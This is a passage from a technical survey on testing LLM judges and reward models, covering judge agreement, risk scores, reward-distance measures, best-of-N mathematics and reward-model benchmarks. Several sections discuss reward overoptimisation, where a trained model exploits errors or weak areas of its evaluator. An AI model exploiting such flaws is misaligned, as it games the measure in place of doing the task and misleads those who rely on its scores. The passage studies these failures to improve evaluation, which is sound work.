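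Modeling the dependence between judges better can help in principle. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes an extreme case in which each judge votes yes half the time whatever the true label, so its votes alone carry no information. But the judges tend to vote alike when the label is positive and not when it is negative. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, while one that uses the pattern of agreement becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows. Agreement is informative here only because its pattern depends on the true label, and a tester without labels has to assume that pattern.

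### Agreement with each other and with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement among LLM judges with agreement among human raters. Five judges and three raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The researchers always correlated individual judges with individual raters, so the comparison is fair.

The last column of the table uses the attenuation formula to remove noise. It divides the correlation between judges and people by the square root of the product of the other two correlations. The result estimates how closely the judges' shared view matches the people's shared view.

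| Criterion | Between judges | Between people | Between judges and people | Shared views, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

Mukherjee and colleagues class two of their criteria as subjective. On these, judges agree with each other about as well as people do, but agreement between judges and people is only 58% and 66% of the agreement among people. On task quality, which has checkable requirements, it is 88%.

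Judges still agree with each other more than with people on task quality, and the gap of 0.112 is as large as the one for hallucinations. But on task quality, judges come much closer to the level of agreement between people.

If judges and people were measuring the same thing with independent noise, the corrected figures would all be close to 1. Adding judges won't remove the disagreement, because the average of a very large panel would approach the judges' shared view, which correlates at only about 0.58 with the people's shared view on linguistic acceptability. The people may be wrong in some cases, especially about hallucinations, which a rater can easily miss.

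*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) argues that agreement shows competence only where the truth is the only thing competent judges share. On matters of taste, they may share a convention instead, and weighting judges by agreement would then reward conformity. Nordfors adds that consistency cannot establish truth either.

In Nordfors's game, 12 models write analogies and grade one another. For factual accuracy, he weights each judge by how closely it agrees with the others, and agreement with highly weighted judges counts for more. For beauty and similar criteria, he weights judges by how stable their rankings are when the score of a reference example changes. The models' total ratings correlated at 0.98 with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions.

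The correlation shows that models can rank one another well overall without an answer key. It is weaker evidence about individual verdicts, because strong models tend to do well on most tests. Also, four of the five models on the final grading council came from Anthropic, and judges from one developer may agree because they had similar training. Nordfors's weights don't distinguish this from agreement on the facts.

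### Finding the verdicts most likely to be wrong

A tester may want to know which verdicts to send to a person, even if the panel's overall accuracy remains uncertain. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate a risk score for each item from three signals:

- how evenly the panel is divided;
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from a prediction based on the other judges;
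- how much the verdicts change when the researchers alter the order of the answers or the grading instructions.

They convert each signal to a percentile, so that 0.9 means higher than 90% of items in an unlabelled reference set, and combine them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

An unusually high value on any one signal raises the estimated risk. The third signal is included because the panel's judges may all confidently make the same error. Ba and colleagues used labels only to test the scores. The table shows the panel's error rate on all test items and on the half with the lowest estimated risk.

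| Benchmark | All items | Safest half, new score | Safest half, Dawid–Skene uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| HaluEval (hallucinations) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| LLMBar (instruction following) | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |

The score helps decide what to review first, but the half it rates safest still contains many apparent errors. On Chatbot Arena, some of these are probably reasonable disagreements with a single voter. MMLU has an answer key, so most of its remaining 6.2% are probably real mistakes that the panel made with little sign of doubt.

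### What a failure proves and what can still pass

A failed check gives firmer information than a passed one. For each check, there is a bad judge or panel that would pass.

| Check | What a failure proves | What could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The verdict depends partly on chance | A judge that gives every answer a 7 |
| Swapped order | At least one of two verdicts is wrong | A judge that always picks the longer answer |
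| Cycles | At least one of three verdicts is wrong, if the answers have a true order | Any reward model that scores answers separately |
| Linked questions | At least one answer is wrong | A judge with mistaken but compatible beliefs |
| Harmless edits | Something irrelevant affects the verdict | A judge that gives every answer a 7 |
| Edits that should change the verdict | The judge misses some changes of that kind | A judge that changes its verdict after any edit |
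| Agreement among judges | At least one judge is wrong, if only one verdict is correct | A panel with a shared bias |

Using several checks together rules out more bad judges. The judge that always picks the longer answer, for example, would miss a wrong dose that left the length unchanged. But a judge could pass every check in the table and still miss a particular assistant's mistakes if none of the edits resembled them.

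In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) use such checks only to decide which judges are worth an expert's time. They screened five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students and kept a local judge if its agreement with two commercial judges was not detectably lower than the commercial judges' agreement with each other. Even a poor judge may pass if there are too few items to detect its lower agreement.

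The screening found some answers that had been cut off. It also showed that one commercial judge had reported hallucinations that no other judge supported. That judge may have been wrong, or it may have been the only one to detect a real problem. No dental expert has yet graded the answers to determine which.

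## Mathematical results: why errors among the highest-scored outputs count most

A judge can do well in every kind of test described so far and still fail in use, because those tests average over many outputs, while best-of-N sampling and training favour the answers with the highest scores. The judge's mistakes about low-scoring answers therefore rarely affect users. Several mathematical results show how much more its mistakes about the highest-scored answers matter. Most of these results assume the true quality of every output is known, so they separate the judge's errors from errors in the labels.

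### Comparing a learned reward with the true one

The earliest of these results come from reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between states and a reward function assigns each move a numerical score. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing moves. In a test environment, the designers know the true reward function, so they can compare a learned one with it directly.

Two reward functions with very different values can lead to the same behaviour, so subtracting one from the other is not a good way to compare them. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the behaviour. Neither does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards. These additions cancel along a route, except for a term that depends on the starting state.

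Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The average is over random states S and S′ and random actions A. This removes any added Φ terms.
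2. Calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of moves.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones.

When an assistant gives one answer to one question, there are no later moves and γ is 0. The first step then just subtracts the average score for the question, and EPIC becomes a correlation between the two sets of adjusted scores.

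Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong function. If D is the EPIC distance, the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the learned function is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true rewards. K depends on the sample. It has to be large enough that no move is more than K times as common under the optimised policies as in the sample. If a policy makes a move half the time and the sample contains it once in 10,000 moves, K is at least 5,000 and the guarantee is nearly worthless.

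Gleave and colleagues illustrated this with a reward function called Mirage, built for an agent in a maze. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for three samples of moves, and the true return after training (higher is better). An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

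| Reward function | Random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When tested on random or expert moves, Mirage looks better than any of the learned functions, yet the agent trained on it performs worst. Random moves rarely reach the remote spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. The mixture includes enough visits to that spot to expose the fault. But whoever chose the mixture knew where the fault was, and someone testing a real reward model would not know this.

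In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that the EPIC bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity, ‖R‖₂. If the best and worst policies differ by only one point of return, one point is the largest possible loss, but ‖R‖₂ may still be 100. They define a family of distances that limit the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, and prove that EPIC gives no such guarantee. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one of their distances correlated with the actual loss at 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate was about 0.90 for two reward functions whose true distance is zero.

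Skalse and colleagues also explain that accuracy on a test set is not enough, because it covers only the outputs in the set and optimisation changes which outputs appear. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low average error does not ensure a good policy.

A small example shows how this can happen even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

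π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ),

where π₀ is the starting model and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the evaluator correctly gives 0.5 to every medical answer but one. The exception is a worthless answer that the assistant gives once in 10,000 times, and the evaluator gives it a 1. The average error is 0.0001. With λ = 0.1, optimisation raises the share of worthless answers to only 1.5%, but with λ = 0.05 it raises the share to 69%. The average error on the starting model's answers is the same in both cases, so it could not have warned anyone.

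### What an error costs at each score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how the cost of an error depends on the score at which it occurs. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- the starting model's answers have true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an answer's reward is also its percentile;
- the evaluator's score depends only on the true reward, through some function f;
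- f rearranges the scores without changing their even spread;
- training reaches the exact optimum given above.

Under these assumptions the evaluator's errors do not change how far the trained model drifts from the starting model. The average true reward after training is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/λ) du / [λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)],

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an answer with score u. Each score therefore has a weight of e^(u/λ), which grows exponentially. With λ = 0.1, an error at a score of 1 counts 22,000 times as much as an error of the same size at 0.

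Zhang and colleagues compare an evaluator that reverses the order of the best 10% of answers with one that reverses the order of the worst 10%. The formula implies that reversing the best answers does e^(0.9/λ) times as much harm as reversing the worst. That ratio is 2.5 when λ is 1 and about 8,100 when λ is 0.1.

The ratio is so large mainly because errors among the lowest-scored outputs barely reduce the average true reward. The table gives this average for several values of λ, where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The last column adds a case that Zhang and colleagues do not consider, in which the evaluator swaps the scores of the best 1% and the worst 1%.

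| λ | No errors | Worst 10% reversed | Best 10% reversed | Best 1% and worst 1% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.572 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.806 |
| 0.04 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.925 | 0.741 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.364 |

Zhang and colleagues write that performance collapses when the evaluator is wrong about the best answers. With the best 10% reversed, though, the average still approaches 0.9 as optimisation gets stronger, because the highest-scored answer is better than 90% of the others. A collapse requires either a much larger reversed share or bad answers among the top scores. The swap affects far fewer answers than the reversal but does much more damage, because it gives top scores to the worst answers. The damage from an error thus depends on both the score the answer receives and how much the evaluator overrates it.

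The assumption about f also leaves out ordinary noise. It implies that two answers of equal quality always get equal scores, but a real evaluator may overrate one and underrate the other.

### Rubrics that separate excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with rubrics as the reward. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that an answer satisfies. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two strong answers and adding criteria that told them apart.

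One prompt described a girl with signs of a blood clot behind the eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right diagnosis, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then revised the rubric, and its changes included a new criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging. Under the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers varied the answers used for refinement, taking strong ones from Qwen3-8B and weak ones from its base version. The table first shows how often each type of rubric matched GPT-4.1's preference between two answers, with ties counted as wrong. It then shows the results of training on medical prompts. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with rubrics from experts.

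| Answers used to refine the rubric | Match on strong answers | Match on weak answers | Win rate after training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
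| Four pairs from 16 models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In the cleanest comparison, between the two single-pair rows, using the stronger model's answers made the rubric better on strong answers and slightly worse on weak ones, and the trained model improved. With 1,000 prompts, each match rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so these differences are not large by comparison. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the rubric with the better match on strong answers produced the weaker model. Both rubrics also improved on weak answers, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy on strong answers alone caused the gains.

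GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences for the accuracy test and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three so that a mismatch between rubric writer and judge could not affect the results, following a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023. The win rates therefore measure how closely the trained model's outputs matched GPT-4.1's preferences, and any mistaken preference would count as quality in all three.

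HealthBench scores provide a partial check on win rates, and the two do not always rise together. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on GPT-4.1's preferences, adding answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the training data raised the final win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. The refined rubrics raised both, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

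### The best-of-N identity

For best-of-N sampling the calculation needs fewer assumptions. The simplest case is a judge that only passes or fails answers, where the assistant picks at random among those that pass. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the formula for the chance of picking a good answer:

[1 − (1 − q)^N] · p·Se/q + (1 − q)^N · p(1 − Se)/(1 − q).

Here p is the share of good answers, Se is the judge's sensitivity and q is the share of all answers that it passes. The second term covers the case in which the judge fails every answer. If half the answers are good, the medical judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 raises the chance of selecting a good answer from 50% with one sample to 79% with four. The chance then levels off at 82%, the share of passed answers that are good. Halving the judge's false positive rate would raise that limit to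 90%, but halving its false negative rate would raise it to only 83%. With many samples, at least one good answer will probably pass, so wrongly rejecting a few does little harm.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend this to evaluators with fine-grained scores. Replace each answer's score with its percentile u among the assistant's possible answers to the question, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that percentile. An answer at percentile u wins if the other N − 1 answers all fall below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N answers could be the winner, so the expected quality of the selected answer is

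V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

Gui and colleagues credit the identity to earlier work and use it to study the highest-scored outputs. The factor N·u^(N−1) is the weight on percentile u, and as N grows, the weight quickly shifts towards the top percentiles.

| N | Winners from the top 10% of scores | Winners from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
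| 256 | almost 100% | 92% |

Near the top of the scale, u^(N−1) is close to e^(−(N−1)(1−u)). So if the scores are percentiles, best-of-N weights errors much as Zhang and colleagues' formula does with λ = 1/(N − 1). For example, choosing the best of 26 answers corresponds roughly to λ = 0.04.

Several consequences follow from the identity. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or recalibrating the scale changes nothing. Drawing one more answer changes the expected quality by

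V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u),

which can be negative only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that answers with higher scores are worse on average than answers with somewhat lower ones. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same or only falls. A developer who knows V can then stop at the first N where another sample doesn't help.

A fault among the very highest scores is also hard to detect when N is small. If two evaluators differ only in the top share δ of scores, and quality runs from 0 to 1, their values of V(N) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this limit is less than one percentage point when N is 8 and about 63 points when N is 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no test with up to K samples per question can rule out a fall in V(N) at some larger N.

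### Three kinds of error tail

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and quality has a maximum. An extremely high score can then come from a good answer with a large error or a bad answer with an even larger one. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

The figures below give the probability that an answer with a given score is good, for errors drawn from each of three standard distributions at unit scale. Half the answers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0).

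| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality, because as the score rises, a worse answer with a larger error becomes less and less likely compared with a better answer with a smaller error. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor per point, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger and the quality of best-of-N levels off. Student's t has heavy tails, so very large errors are not especially rare. At a score of 100, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so the score is almost no evidence of the answer's quality. As N grows, the quality of best-of-N returns to that of a random pick. Gui and colleagues calculate that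 the best N in this example is 11.

A better evaluator of the same type only delays the decline in quality as N grows. In simulations with very heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually causes the same decline, even if the rest are light-tailed.

Bell-shaped errors can do more harm than heavy-tailed ones if their size depends on answer quality. When scores for bad answers vary more than scores for good ones, the highest scores come mostly from bad answers, and best-of-N can do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues simulated such an evaluator. It ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but selection got worse beyond N = 32.

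Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat this case as a race between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest among the wrong ones. With normally distributed scores, best-of-N improves at first and later fails if correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread. The highest wrong score catches up at roughly

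N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong.

This threshold is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose correct answers average one point more than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. N* is then about 7 if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A tester would need very accurate estimates of the spreads to choose N this way. Yano and colleagues propose estimating the two groups without labels, by splitting the scores into two bell curves and treating the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It is risky to assume that the two groups are correct and wrong answers, because an evaluator that scores long answers higher would also produce two groups.

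### Tail excess and the public candidate pools

Gui and colleagues propose a direct test of the top. *Tail excess* is the average true quality of the answers in the top slice of scores, minus the average quality of all answers:

T = (average of Q(u) for u above τ) − (average of Q(u) over all u),

where τ is the percentile at which the slice begins. If T is negative, a random answer is better on average than one that the evaluator scores highly.

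They applied the test to answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a public benchmark for reward models. It has 32 answers to each prompt, each marked correct or incorrect. The answers come from four language models. Thirteen reward models on five tasks gave 65 combinations, and the top slice contained the four highest-scoring answers of the 32. Tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

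| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Correctness lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

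Four of these reward models rank fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and the other two barely exceed half. Their errors are not confined to the highest-scored outputs, and an ordinary ranking test would have revealed the problem. Only Eurus met the researchers' strict definition of a rise followed by a fall.

Gui and colleagues then tested whether tail excess predicts where a limit on N would help. They split each combination's prompts in half, used one half to measure tail excess and choose a limit, and checked the result on the other half. They then swapped the halves, for 130 trials in total. The limit clearly helped in nine, eight of them on MBPP+. Given one trial where the limit helped and one where it did not, tail excess identifies the right one 98.3% of the time. The share of correctly ranked pairs does so 97.2% of the time, but nine positive trials are too few to show which predictor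 is better. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, does so 35.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

This is weak evidence that such failures are rare in current systems, because the answers came from older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The averages also combine very different cases. On MBPP+, Eurus's tail excess was +0.130 for programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 for programs by Claude 3 Haiku, so a developer would have to repeat the test whenever the assistant changes.

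Even the format of the input can matter. A Tulu reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Given both question and answer, it had a tail excess of +0.054 in the top 1%. Given only the answer, formatted as a user's message, it had a tail excess of −0.031, and correctness fell by six percentage points between N = 4 and N = 256. The fault disappeared when the usual message format was restored with a placeholder in place of the question. The missing question alone therefore does not explain the failure, and the changed format probably contributed to it.

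### When the labels at the top are wrong

Gui and colleagues treat the recorded results as true. The derivation below, which is not from their paper, shows what happens to tail excess when some of those results are wrong.

Suppose the labels wrongly fail a share fn of correct answers and wrongly pass a share fp of incorrect ones, at every score. At percentile u, the share of answers labelled correct is then

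fp + J · Q(u), with J = 1 − fn − fp,

where J is Youden's J for the labels. As with the gap between two systems' pass rates, taking a difference removes fp, so the measured tail excess is J times the true one. As long as the labels are better than chance, the sign is right. The whole curve V(N) shrinks in the same way, which leaves the best N unchanged.

For example, suppose 50% of all answers and 45% of those in the top slice are correct, so the true tail excess is −0.05. If both error rates are 0.05, J is 0.9 and the measured tail excess is −0.045, so the fault is still visible.

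Now suppose the labels wrongly pass 15% of the incorrect answers in the top slice, and still only 5% elsewhere. The share labelled correct in the slice is

0.95 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.51.

Compared with an overall average of 0.50, the excess is +0.01, so the fault no longer shows. If the slice is one eighth of all answers, as in Gui and colleagues' test, its extra errors also raise the overall average slightly, which reduces the excess to +0.003. For a very small slice, a false positive rate of about 13% is enough to hide the fault.

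False positives in the reference labels may well concentrate among the highest-scored outputs, because a wrong answer that looks right to the evaluator may also mislead a physician or pass a test suite. The risk is greatest if the evaluator learned from the same kind of label, because it will have learned to give high scores where those labels are too lenient.

False failures at the top have the opposite effect. If 55% of the top answers are correct, the true excess is +0.05. But if the labels wrongly fail 15% of the correct answers at the top and 5% elsewhere, the measured excess in a thin top slice would be −0.01, and the tester would blame a sound evaluator. This explanation is worth checking because all six failures in the public pools were in programming, where test suites sometimes reject correct code.

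A higher false failure rate among the top-scored programs could explain the mildest failure but hardly the worst. Suppose half the programs are correct both overall and in a thin top slice, so the true excess is zero. The tests' false failure rate would then have to be about 3 points higher in that slice than elsewhere to produce Eurus's −0.014, and 31 points higher to produce Starling's −0.157.

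### How many labels the top slice needs

Suppose a tester knows the overall average well and labels n answers from the top slice, each for a different question. When about half of them are correct, the standard error is 0.5/√n. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero, the excess has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

n ≈ 1.96 / (measured excess)².

| Measured tail excess | Labels needed in the top slice |
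|---|---|
| −0.157 | 80 |
| −0.05 | 780 |
| −0.045 | 970 |
| −0.014 | 10,000 |

Because the required number of labels grows with 1/J², label errors with a J of 0.9 raise it from about 780 to 970. On MBPP+, Gui and colleagues had about 2,000 labels in each top slice, enough by this standard to detect an excess of −0.03. Eurus's excess of −0.014 is much smaller in magnitude, and it turned slightly positive when they widened the slice from four answers to eight. The standard is only approximate for their data, because comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but four answers to one question carry less information than four answers to four different questions.

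A tester cannot find out that false positives concentrate at the top by collecting more labels of the same kind, and has to re-check labels in the slice by a more reliable method. In the example, telling a false positive rate of 15% from one of 5% takes about 53 incorrect answers, which means re-checking roughly 100 answers in all. Showing that the true excess is negative would take about 320 re-checked answers, if the tester also has thousands of ordinary labels in the slice and an accurate overall average, and uses the average difference between the old and new labels as a correction, as in prediction-powered inference.

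The answers the evaluator scores highest are easier to find than answers that truly deserve a 10, because the evaluator's own scores identify them. To test selection from 100 samples, the company can generate 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions, score all 100,000 automatically and have physicians label only the 1,000 answers that scored highest for their question.

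## Selection and training experiments: whether a good test score predicts a good result

Using an evaluator shows directly how much harm its errors do, which counting them does not. Researchers collect several reward models or judges and score each one on a test. They then use each one to pick outputs by best-of-N, or to train a copy of the same language model, and measure the quality of the resulting outputs. They correlate the test scores with these quality measurements. If the correlation is high, a developer can choose an evaluator by its test score and skip the training runs, which take far more compute.

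When test scores are correlated with final results, each evaluator is a single data point, however many questions the test contains. Someone also has to grade the final results, which brings back the problem of uncertain labels.

### One reward model in place of the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided uncertain reference labels by treating the scores of one reward model, the "gold" model, as correct by definition. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained other reward models of various sizes (the "proxies") on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

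A single pool of answers is enough to trace the whole best-of-N curve. The calculation is the best-of-N identity for a finite pool. Sort M answers by proxy score, and the gold score of the answer in place k from the bottom gets a weight of

C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and N = 2, for example, the weights from bottom to top are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. This covers every possible draw at once, so it is much less noisy than simulating draws.

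*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. One formula combining a square root and a logarithm fitted the results well across proxy sizes, preference noise levels and optimisation methods.

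The gold design gives exact results, but its ground truth is itself a learned evaluator. Any bias in the gold model counts as quality, as with GPT-4.1's preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The design therefore shows that optimisation can make a proxy's scores diverge from those of the model that labelled its training data. People might see quality fall before or after the gold score does.

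### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes as the final measure instead. The benchmark contains 16,038 preferences from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, as well as the pools of 32 answers that Gui and colleagues later reused.

To find out which scores on the benchmark matter, Frick and colleagues ran nine reward models through the same training procedure:

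1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scored them. Its favourite became the "chosen" answer, and an answer at a random rank became the "rejected" one, with the same rank for all nine reward models.
3. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones and doesn't need the reward model during training.
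4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models blind, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

After training, the nine models had Arena scores from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. The best model would beat it in about 55% of votes, and four of the nine were no better than the original.

Accuracy on individual human preferences predicted these scores best. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 chatbots in the right order had almost no correlation with the scores, perhaps because averaging over thousands of answers hides the errors on single pairs that affect training. Using a reward model's weakest categories of prompt instead of its average raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area of the reward model during training.

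Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the results. But Frick and colleagues had picked only popular, recent reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the differences in score were small and may have reflected how closely developers had tuned the models to the benchmark. It doesn't follow that a reward model with a poor RewardBench score would have done well.

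The overall correlation of 0.77 between the new benchmark and the votes is also uncertain. It is based on only nine reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category with the votes. Even if none were truly related to the votes, the highest correlation would be expected to reach about 0.7 by chance. Testing more reward models would reduce the uncertainty, but collecting more votes would hardly help, since sampling noise accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the nine Arena scores.

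### RewardBench 2 and questions with many right answers

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 with this use in mind. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots, and they checked for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Without that check, a reward model could do well on both the benchmark and the final tests because it had already seen the questions. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%.

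| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Highest score among leading models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle | 87.2% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a constraint such as avoiding a letter | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong result | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a risky request wrongly | 96.9% |
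| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | They fall outside a set of correct answers | 90.6% |

The Ties domain contains questions like "Name a colour of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 9, "green" 5 and "brown" 4. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but "red" is 4 points above "green", while "green" is only 1 point above "brown". Training with these scores would push a model more strongly towards always saying "red" than towards replacing "brown" with "green".

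This is one of the few tests of how an evaluator treats several equally good answers at the top of the scale. It works because everyone can agree on which answers are correct. It doesn't cover cases where people disagree about that, such as a medical answer that one physician rates 8 and another 5.

In the selection experiment, a small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. Factuality was the most predictive of the benchmark's six domains. Focus and Ties were less predictive because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

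With 113 reward models, sampling error is small. But they ranged from poor to excellent, and a wide range raises the correlation, as it does when a judge is tested on a broad mixture of answers. If a developer is choosing among reward models whose scores vary only a quarter as much, the same relationship gives a correlation of about 0.40.

RewardBench 2 scores were much more weakly linked to results after training. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained by DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models led to worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all led to about the same average as DPO.

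Some of the reward models with the highest scores did badly in PPO training. The researchers had built these on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different lineage from Tulu, the model being trained, although both descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Results also dropped when a reward model had learned from different prompts from those used in PPO. A lighter penalty for drifting from the starting model did not remove the effect of lineage.

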